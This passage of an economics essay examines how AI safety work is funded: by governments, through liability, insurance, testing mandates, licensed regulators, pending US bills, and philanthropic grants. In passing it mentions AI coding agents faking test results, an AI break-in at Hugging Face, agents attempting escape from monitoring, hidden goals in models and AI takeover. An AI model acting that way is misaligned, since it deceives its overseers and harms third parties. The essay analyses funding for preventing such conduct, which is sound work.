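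METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that its funders' interests haven't silenced it, but they don't show whether those interests kept other investigations from being funded. Donors could make that easier to judge by publishing what they own, but when the *New York Times* asked which nonprofit now holds the Moskovitz stake, the couple's spokesman declined to say.

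## Whether governments will pay or make companies pay

Government money would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, because a treasury rarely owns shares in an AI developer. Governments can also order developers to pay, which no donor can do. Donors might hope that governments will take over funding AI safety, since they already supply most of the money for neglected-disease research, but every government has reasons to let others pay.

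### Why a state might hold back

Suppose a research programme would cost $1 billion and make AI a little safer everywhere, and this is worth $50 to each of the world's 8 billion people. The total benefit is $400 billion. A country of 10 million people would get $500 million of that, half of what the programme costs, so a government that considers only the benefit to its own citizens would not fund it. People born later would benefit too, but they can't vote for the government that paid.

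Voters don't reward prevention much, even when it protects them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) studied American disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 in later damage.

A state can lose more by restraining its own AI developers than by funding safety research. Research takes public money, but the state keeps the results even if no other country contributes. If it makes its developers slow down, it may lose jobs, tax revenue and military power to a rival, and the developers might move to countries with looser rules. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each state fears that its competitors will put their resources into offensive AI or economic advantage instead of safety. We should therefore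 expect governments to fund research more readily than they restrain their own companies.

### Safety as a global public good

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the report by Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from British, American and Chinese institutions, in March 2025. They treat the low risk itself as the public good. Like a stable climate, it benefits every country, and no country can use it up. The means of providing it are often not public goods themselves. For example, a country can keep a testing method to itself to protect a technical lead.

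The report compares four international statements, which differ on what the public good is. A 2024 statement from Venice emphasises safety methods and verification, the Manhattan Declaration emphasises shared scientific knowledge, and a Chinese working report emphasises the ability to govern AI. A UN advisory body emphasises all of these, plus the capacity to develop AI. A government that promised to fund "AI safety as a global public good" could therefore mean anything from mathematical research to computing equipment for poor countries.

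The report also raises doubts about the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may get away with doing less. Companies may cut their own research if governments expect them to give away the results. Some may also claim that work that makes models more capable is safety work. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development. They had a similar fear in climate negotiations, where governments agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities".

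The doubt about responsibility matters most for funding. The public-good argument supports using taxes to pay for knowledge, but it is a poor reason for taxpayers to pay for precautions that a developer should take anyway.

### A country that would gain enough alone

A large country may gain enough to pay by itself, like the large developer that would fund the $100 million safety method alone. If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $340 billion to the 340 million people in the United States. The US government should therefore be willing to pay $100 billion for a programme that achieved this, even if no other country contributed. Norway, with 5.6 million people, would gain about $5.6 billion and could let the United States pay.

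So free-riding explains well why Norway might not pay, but it is a weak explanation for the United States. A superpower would still spend too little, because it ignores what other countries gain. But if its leaders believed that the risk was this large and that a programme could reduce it, they would have a selfish reason to spend far more than they do.

States also have a security motive to act on AI safety, which they mostly lack with neglected diseases. Tsetse flies won't spread sleeping sickness in Washington, but a terrorist could use an AI model to attack the city's water supply. Blomquist and colleagues agree that a national security framing attracts attention and money, but warn that it may also narrow the range of risks governments consider and make international cooperation harder. If a state classified its safety research, no one else could use it, and the research would no longer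 be a public good.

### What governments spend

Published budgets are small, and they cover different things.

| Body | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Testing models and research |
| The institute's Alignment Project | £27 million, including company and donor money | Grants for alignment research |
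| Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in 2024, under its earlier name | Testing and standards |
| EU AI Office | €9 million in a 2025 tender, one part of its budget | Outside technical help with testing |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from the 2024 budget | Research |
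| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Testing and advice |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million is part of a £2 billion allocation for AI, which Highways Magazine says runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million gives the institute £60 million a year, or about $80 million. Britain spends the most of the countries in the table, but this is only about 0.002 percent of its GDP. Most of Jones's simulations for the United States supported spending at least 1 percent of GDP.

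Governments gave about $2.6 billion to neglected-disease research in 2023, more than 30 times the institute's annual budget. Intelligence agencies may also fund AI safety in secret, and the field is younger. Still, security concerns haven't yet led governments to spend as much on AI safety as they do on neglected diseases.

How much of the benefit a country captures does seem to influence what its government buys. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security items worth £415 million. The institute gets £120 million, and the other £295 million goes to detecting biological threats, developing treatments and defending British networks. Britain captures more of the benefit from that other work than it would from alignment theory. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though supplying the credits probably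 costs them less than that. The same package adds £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, so a treasury can end up with shares to protect after all.

Governments pay for some research that companies neglect. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes grants in mathematics, learning theory and economics, including one to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. Other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian governments. Because the backers pooled their money, no company had to fund the theorists alone.

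The pool may not last. The AI Security Institute said the next round would open in the summer, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants. An earlier £5 million fund offered up to £200,000 per project and concentrated on national security topics such as preventing misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

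ARIA's annual budget will rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering. But ARIA funds research in many fields, and nothing guarantees that AI safety will get a share of the increase.

### Liability

Governments can also leave the spending to companies and change the law so that companies lose money when they harm outsiders. According to Lawfare, the threat of damages or a costly settlement can persuade a company to adopt safer practices.

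Under a negligence rule, a victim such as Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it would have to prove only that OpenAI's models caused the damage. The Institute for Law & AI prefers strict liability because it wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe. A developer that only has to defend its safety plan in court may focus on meeting formal requirements instead.

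A model bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat developing a frontier AI model as "abnormally dangerous", as courts have long treated blasting with explosives. The developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm and couldn't argue in its defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that make someone else cover the developer's losses.

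Critics say strict liability would hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete because developers don't receive all the benefits they create. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits and $3 billion of expected harm, but its developer earns only $2 billion from it. The model is worth releasing, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would keep it off the market.

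Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody else is well placed to find. A test report that describes a danger is useful evidence for anyone who later sues. The problem should be smaller under strict liability, since a developer has to pay for a fault even if it didn't know about it. But the report could still help victims trace the harm to the developer, and under any rule they can't collect more than the company owns.

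### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could bring in money that the company doesn't have. The company that turned down a $2 billion measure to halve a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion accident would buy it if the law required full insurance. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the measure and $5 billion with it, so the company would save $3 billion after paying for the measure.

This works only if the insurer can tell which developers have taken the measure. If it charges every developer the same premium, the measure saves the company nothing, whereas without insurance it was worth $1 billion to the company. Insurance would then give the company less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard.

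*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm enough to outweigh the carelessness that being insured can encourage. Insurers can inspect customers, make safety practices a condition of cover and charge careless companies more. But some have set premiums too low to win business, and others have encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality or hide information. According to the paper, insurance will probably help most with large accidents that hurt third parties.

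Its proposed insurance mandate would cover only catastrophic risks at a few major developers, preferably through a jointly owned insurer. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns just to insure itself, because they leave the risk with that company. The author works for an AI insurance company, though that company didn't fund the research.

American nuclear operators already share some of their liability. After a serious accident at one plant, the others can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, so each operator has a reason to care how the others run their reactors.

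But nobody could sell the $1 trillion policy, because the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, was only around $700 billion in 2024. The law would need a ceiling, and the public would carry the risk above it. The premium is also hard to set because no such accident has ever happened. If the insurer thought the chance was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the measure would cut the premium by only $500 million, too little for the company to buy the measure.

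### Testing before release

A government can also forbid developers to release models they haven't tested. The developer pays for the testing and has to delay the release, but its rivals have to wait as well.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In spring 2026, Anthropic was spending more than $1 million on computing every half hour.

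The biggest difficulty is deciding what to require. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A mandate would give evaluators paying customers, but those customers would want the cheapest test that satisfied the law, so somebody else would probably have to pay to invent a better one.

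### Licensed private regulators

In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private firms to check whether AI developers meet them. Each developer has to hire one of these firms. Supporters hope that competition among the firms will produce better methods than a ministry would.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay private AI regulators. In the basic race, two developers choose whether to take precautions. Suppose skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed and the prize is large. In the model, the two developers would be better off if they both took precautions whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 50 percent, but they settle on doing so only when it exceeds about 83 percent. These figures ignore harm to everyone else, so the public would want precautions at much lower risk.

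Each regulator then decides whether to invest in good tests. Developers see its choice before deciding how careful to be. Suppose good tests cost $1 million per developer and bad ones cost nothing. The model compares two ways of paying:

- With a "bounty", the government pays, say, $3 million for each unsafe developer a regulator catches. If the regulator invests, the developers behave safely, so it catches nobody and loses $1 million. It does better with useless tests, and the developers then take risks.
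- With a "vigilant" payment, the government pays $3 million unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught. A regulator that invests earns $2 million. One that doesn't invest earns nothing if the government discovers what it missed.

The second scheme pays for deterrence, which is what the public wants, but the government has to know what a good regulator should have caught. That requires some of the expertise it was trying to buy, and Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. They also find that these schemes can slow developers down unnecessarily when the risk is low, though less than direct government regulation would. The model assumes that each developer is matched with a regulator, but real developers might look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies.

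### The bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, the US Congress hadn't passed a law imposing any of these remedies on frontier developers. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators to keep strong state laws and require independent audits.

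*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would do the testing | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
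| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The two bills that rely on independent organisations resemble a regulatory market. The SAFE AI Act would rely on taxpayer-funded evaluators instead.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description almost exactly. The act may not cover a model that helps a terrorist design a virus, because the model would be doing what its user asked. That will depend on the final wording and on how courts interpret "unintended".

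In October Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

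The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Its sponsors' November outline included civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

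Companies also try to shape the rules they will have to pay to follow. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The bill is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier support for SB 53, though a company can want a law that binds its rivals and still prefer a mild one.

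The White House has moved faster than Congress on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That could shift some evaluation costs to companies within weeks, but a president can drop such a policy much more easily than a law.

### Could a purchase commitment work for safety?

Donors or governments could instead promise to pay for a safety breakthrough, as they did for the pneumococcal vaccine, but they would first have to define success. For a vaccine, regulators could use trials to check whether it protected children from a known disease.

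Suppose funders promised $500 million for a tool that finds hidden goals in AI models. They could test each tool on 100 models with planted goals and pay if it found at least 95 of them with few false alarms. Researchers would then build tools to find planted goals. A goal that arose by accident in training might look different, so the funders could owe $500 million for a tool that can't find such goals.

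They could let a panel of experts refuse payment in such cases. But a company would then worry that the panel would find an excuse not to pay after the company had spent its money on research. This is a version of the hold-up problem that purchase commitments are supposed to solve.

Mathematical proof comes closer to a vaccine trial. Blomquist and colleagues name formal verification, which proves that software meets a written specification, as an area where one breakthrough could serve everyone. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust a panel's judgment. But nobody knows how to write a specification that captures everything people mean by "safe", so software could meet its specification and still be unsafe.

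Funders could also pay only when developers use the tool, just as the vaccine donors paid only for doses that countries wanted. This would protect funders less than it protected the vaccine donors, because a health ministry has little reason to give children a useless vaccine, but a developer might run a useless safety tool if somebody else paid for it and it impressed regulators.

England's antibiotic contracts suggest a more practical version. A government could pay evaluators a fixed annual fee to keep staff and equipment ready to test a new model or investigate an accident. The government would know what it was buying, and the evaluators would be paid even if no accident happened. The fee wouldn't reward anyone for discovering a better method, so early research would still need grants.

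### Which work each remedy would move

| Remedy | Work it would move, and to whom | Work it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Public research budgets | Testing methods, biosecurity and some alignment theory, to taxpayers | Research with little visible value to the country paying, and scrutiny of governments themselves |
| Liability | Precautions against harm that victims can trace, to companies | Harm that is untraceable or too large to repay, and research that mainly helps rivals |
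| Compulsory insurance | Inspections and research on existing products, to companies | Speculative theory, and losses above the insurer's ceiling |
| Testing mandates and licensed regulators | Routine evaluation, to companies, or to taxpayers if the government does the testing | Inventing new tests, and checking the regulators |
| Purchase commitments | Tools with a measurable result, to taxpayers if governments make the promise | Problems that nobody can yet specify |

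Routine evaluation would be the easiest of these to fund without donors, because a law can require it and developers can afford it. Alignment theory is the hardest, because public research budgets are the only one of these remedies that would reliably pay for it. The British programme that funded it has no firm date for another round.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. For at least those 18 months, evaluators that rely on donations would need continued donations or another source of money.

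## What philanthropic money adds when companies also pay

Evaluators who are waiting for a law to take effect have few other sources of income, so a donor who supports them probably adds to total funding. The effect of many other safety grants is less clear, because a developer might soon have paid for the same work. Economists call it crowding out when a grant replaces money that someone else would have spent on the same thing.

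### A $10 million grant

Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a tool that catches coding agents faking their test results. One developer's customers have been complaining about the faked results, and the developer would have paid for an identical tool six months later. Newer methods will make the tool obsolete in five years, whoever pays for it.

The grant puts the tool to use six months sooner. If five years of use are worth $10 million, those six months are worth $1 million. The developer also saves $10 million. If it spends 6 percent of that on other safety work (the share of research computing that Anthropic reported for safety), that adds $600,000. So the donor has bought about $1.6 million of safety, and the developer has $9.4 million left for other things, such as making its models more capable.

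Donors rarely know for certain that a company would have paid. If p is the chance that it would have, a grant of size G adds

G × [(1 − p) + p(t + s)]

Here t is the share of the tool's useful life gained by starting early (0.1 in the example), and s is the share of the company's savings that goes to other safety work (0.06). The $10 million grant adds about $4.1 million of safety if p is 70 percent, and about $9.2 million if p is 10 percent.

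Estimating p is the hard part, and research on government grants to companies doesn't settle its value. Scott Wallsten (2000) studied an American programme for small firms and estimated that its grants replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. But Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed the wider evidence in the same year and found that only about a third of studies showed public money replacing private money.

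### When company spending adjusts

After the Hugging Face break-in, some people in AI safety argued more broadly that a developer keeps adding safety work until the next $1 million would bring it less than $1 million in benefits from satisfied customers and avoided accidents. Suppose it stops at $100 million. If donors supply $20 million of the same work for free, the developer can cut its own spending to $80 million and still get the level of safety it wanted. Donors would have to give more than $100 million before the total rose.

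Varian's model, in which two parties' efforts add up, gives the same result. Each unit of effort from a donor replaces one unit from the developer.

The argument's second step is that widely publicized accidents make companies, voters and governments take the danger more seriously, which raises spending on safety. A grant that prevents a small accident also prevents the alarm it would have caused. So even work that no company would have funded may add little in the long run if it mainly keeps today's models from embarrassing their makers.

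This reasoning doesn't apply to work that doesn't make visible accidents much rarer, such as ambitious alignment research, methods for verifying treaties, and campaigns for regulation. It also stops applying once AI systems could take control from people, because a failure then may come without warning.

### How much spending really adjusts

Company spending falls one for one only if the donor's work is a perfect substitute for the company's. Often it isn't.

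The calculation above gave every month of the tool's life equal value. If a developer is about to train its first really dangerous model, the next six months might account for half of the tool's value, in which case the same grant would buy $5.6 million of safety even if the company was certain to pay later. Gan's model of a single developer also supports doing research early. But inventing a tool sooner helps only if developers use it. OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that might have caught the break-in, so a grant to invent it sooner would have changed nothing.

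A donor can also require the developer to publish its tool. If the developer would otherwise have kept the tool secret, publication makes it available to rivals that might have gone without. This advantage disappears if the rivals were about to build their own tools, because the grant then just saves money for several companies instead of one.

Quality can differ too, since a donor can pay to catch the rarest kinds of cheating, which few customers would notice.

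Grants sometimes increase company spending, an effect economists call crowding in. Donors helped pay for early work on learning from human feedback, and companies later spent far more on it. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, was a research nonprofit when Coefficient Giving supported it and is now a start-up with commercial backing.

So the first step holds for work that closely resembles what a developer would release within a few months. A donor should discount such work heavily, but not to zero.

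### Leaving accidents to happen

Some evidence supports the second step. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the break-in, and in September it committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The money will help operators of essential services, first in the United States and later elsewhere. But it will pay for defending other people's systems from AI-enabled attacks, not for keeping OpenAI's own models under control. Some of the commitment will be AI tools, which may cost OpenAI less than their stated value.

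Governments have reacted more slowly. More than four months after the break-in, Congress had passed none of the bills on frontier AI. If a donor lets accidents happen in the hope that they will lead to a stronger law, the law might still not pass.

Allowing an AI accident so that others learn from it would be hard to defend even if it worked. The victims wouldn't have agreed to suffer for that purpose, and nobody can make sure the accident stays small. The argument for allowing one also requires donors to start paying for controls before AI systems become able to take over, and its supporters admit they don't know when that will be. Controls take time to build, so a donor who waited for a clear signal might be too late.

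Publicizing near misses can provide much of the warning that an accident would, without the harm. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons with the whole industry. When a monitoring system stops an AI agent from escaping, other AI developers could learn from it in the same way if the developer had to publish the attempt. Donors can help by funding people who investigate and report near misses, as well as those who prevent them.

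### Why the largest donor wants company

Coefficient Giving is by far the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety, yet in an October 2025 essay it asked other donors to join it. It claims it can usually direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, Moskovitz and Tuna.

Some of the reasons have nothing to do with the size of its budget. Good Ventures declines certain projects that Coefficient thinks are outstanding, including work by some conservative groups on AI policy. Policy groups also need suitable funders. A European group is more persuasive with European donors, and many groups don't want most of their money to come from one source. Suppose a group will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures. Each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures,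 so a $1 million gift can add $2 million to its budget. (The second million isn't free, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something else.)

Coefficient also wants other donors to catch its mistakes. It admits it was slow to see how much technical safety research had become worth funding as AI improved, and it is glad a smaller fund was already paying for some.

The remaining reason is that the whole field has too little money. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024. But AI safety giving has since grown much larger, with estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's grantmakers, adding up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, including some double counting. If climate donors still gave $9 billion to $15 billion a year, they would now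 be giving 5 to 8 times as much as AI safety donors. The ratio is weak evidence of underfunding, because it doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve in either field.

The claim of 2 to 5 times is also Coefficient's own judgement, and Coefficient is recruiting donors to follow its advice. The figure compares one grant with another and doesn't estimate how much safety either would buy.

Grantmakers may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient's staff, says a new employee would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody takes the job, that money usually sits in an account for another year. A reader objected that five good organisations, including METR and Apollo, could each use another $10 million immediately. The reply was that such groups may be seeking other funders, may have uses for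 the money that fall below Coefficient's bar, or may be waiting for a busy employee to review them.

If that is right, adding to Coefficient's budget contributes little at present, because Coefficient isn't limited by its budget. A donor contributes more by finding projects that Coefficient hasn't had time to examine. Donors can crowd out other donors as well as companies, if one pays for a project that another was about to approve.

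### The Resolution grant and other spending

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will get a base of $108 million, some of which it can pass on to other researchers, and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is the only funder so far, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

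Resolution says it wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading AI companies, which work faster and have far more resources. It thinks AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, so money for computing can speed up work that once depended almost entirely on a few people. The $160 million is still less than Anthropic spent on computing power every three days, on average, last spring. Some of the money will presumably go to AI companies, since Resolution plans to pay for AI models to do some of the reasoning.

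A developer seems unlikely to pay for this on the same scale. Resolution hopes to find methods that justify much more confidence in alignment, but it would also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a success. A developer has little commercial reason to buy proof that its next product can't be made safe. OpenAI contributed to Britain's Alignment Project partly to support conceptual work outside the leading companies, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, but Resolution's grant is 21 times as large.

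Political spending is even further from what a developer would normally fund. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on US races by mid-October, supporting candidates from both parties who favour regulation. Some of the donors worked at AI companies. US law bars charities from backing candidates, so this money has to come from individuals and political groups.

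In politics, spending by one side can also bring in money on the other. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, began giving after seeing the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology executives and investors. Industry could respond to safety donors in the same way. So far, groups that favour faster AI development have spent less than their opponents expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because his staff revolted.

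Companies hesitate to train researchers who may leave for a rival, so donors have paid for much of this training. Coefficient supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But some of them join AI companies, so the grants also subsidise those companies' recruitment. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes programmes in which OpenAI and other developers support outside researchers. OpenAI's programme prioritises overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse, two problems that matter to its business.

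| What donors fund | Example | Would a company pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Resolution, $160 million | Only on a small scale |
| Election campaigns for regulation | $48 million on US races | Unlikely, unless the rules hurt rivals more |
| Public data on AI progress | Epoch AI, a research group, $68 million over three years | Rarely, because rivals and critics can use it too |
| Training researchers | MATS and BlueDot's courses | Partly, to recruit staff |
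| Controlling AI agents that may misbehave | Redwood Research, over $70 million over two years | Increasingly, since the Hugging Face break-in |

The first three rows fit the advice based on the equilibrium argument well. The last row is the most exposed to crowding out, because developers that rely on AI agents now need the same methods. But Redwood also investigates accidents, and a developer's own staff can't replace an outside investigator.

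Some neglected work goes unfunded even when donors want to support it, because they receive no promising applications. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says this is true of most of the work funders would like to see. Its examples include policy advice in countries other groups have overlooked, better specifications of how models should behave, and software to secure AI development.

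### Forty billion dollars a year

Donors may soon have far more to spend. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that wealth from AI companies could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Berger assumes that donors will give away 10 percent of those assets each year, or $37 billion across all causes. Total American giving was $617 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also describes a campaign for farm animals that courted AI workers and raised $2.3 million.

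Ten percent a year may be optimistic. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 percent of their assets each year, and *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, predicts that AI donors will end up closer to the low end than the high end. At 5 percent, the $370 billion would yield $18.5 billion a year.

The share that goes to AI safety matters just as much. If donors pay out 5 percent and give a twentieth of it to safety, the field gets about $0.9 billion a year, about half the bulletin's forecast for donor giving in 2026. If they pay out 10 percent and give half of it to safety, the field gets $18.5 billion a year, about ten times the forecast.

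Most of this money is still a promise:

| Source | Promised or held | Approved or paid | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80 percent of their shares, about $112 billion | No total published | No fixed share |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company, about $75 billion, if shareholders agree | No grants announced | No fixed share |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 | $1 billion approved in eight months of 2026, several hundred million dollars paid | An estimated $250 million in 2026 |

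The $75 billion figure is based on the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, as Pollard reports. Anthropic says its board can add another 2 percent of its shares each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But the fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so the 5 percent rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it. Its main example of a use for the money is helping workers displaced by AI. Safety research stays inside Anthropic, and the fund can't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, so it won't pay for one of the things companies are least likely to fund.

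Anthropic's employees are another source of philanthropic money. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, says that about half of them take part in donation matching and that the company matched early employees' donations three to one. These donors choose their own causes.

The OpenAI Foundation shows that a foundation's assets can far exceed its grants. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. That was 0.025 percent of its year-end assets, though it had received nearly all of them late in the year. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reports that the foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, its name for reducing the harm AI might do, but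 has not said how quickly it will spend the money.

Its grants have since increased, and 杨 reports the $1 billion of approvals in 2026. But OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists model safety as one of four areas within AI resilience, alongside biological threats, cyberattacks and effects on young people. The foundation also gave $50 million in October to 163 community groups, including arts organisations and local newsrooms, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The bulletin's figure of $250 million for safety is a guess based on incomplete announcements.

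Unlike other donors, the foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, so it can choose directors who would delay a risky release. Doing so might reduce the value of its own shares.

Coefficient's budget isn't all for safety either. In July it announced $1 billion for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz, again across all its causes.

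Even money meant for safety may be hard to spend well. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes Ransohoff's warning that the new wealth will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. Coefficient says there are already more promising projects than people to work on them. If donors compete for the same few hundred researchers, some of the extra money will raise salaries without producing more research.

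### Rich donors and necessary donors

Donors could therefore remain very large even if no market failure exists. Suppose the commercial case is right, and customers make companies pay for all the safety work worth doing. Those companies would probably prosper and their founders' shares would rise in value, so donors who hold those shares would have more to give when the field needed their money least.

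Bill Gates made his fortune from software, so the Gates Foundation's budget for neglected diseases doesn't depend on whether malaria drugs sell. In AI safety, by contrast, the same companies can be the source of the donations, the safety products and much of the danger. Stan says independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly rises and falls with AI companies' share prices.

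The link between donors' wealth and AI companies' share prices can help. If AI advances faster than people expect and becomes more dangerous, donors may be richer when there is more safety work to fund. But a serious accident could drive share prices down. If Anthropic's price halved, the co-founders' $112 billion pledge would fall in value to $56 billion, perhaps just when governments and developers most wanted outside help.

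A growing donor budget is therefore poor evidence that the market has failed. It is also hard to compare with company spending. The bulletin's forecast of $1.8 billion from donors in 2026 is roughly twice the annual computing cost of Anthropic's narrowly defined safety research, but the computing figure excludes Anthropic's salaries and dual-purpose work, and all spending by other developers.

Whether a donor is needed depends on what would happen if the donor stopped giving. Some of Redwood's research on controlling AI agents would probably continue at developers, which now have their own reasons to fund it. Resolution would have to find another funder quickly or close.

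What a donor's money adds can also change while the donor's budget stays the same. Berger thinks philanthropy should build up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and expects that regulators could later hire some of the people it trains. If a law then made developers pay for routine testing, a foundation that kept paying for 90 percent of it would mainly save the developers money. It would do more good by moving the money to work no one else would fund. Coefficient recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant is small by Coefficient's current standards, but developers probably wouldn't replace it, even under a testing law.
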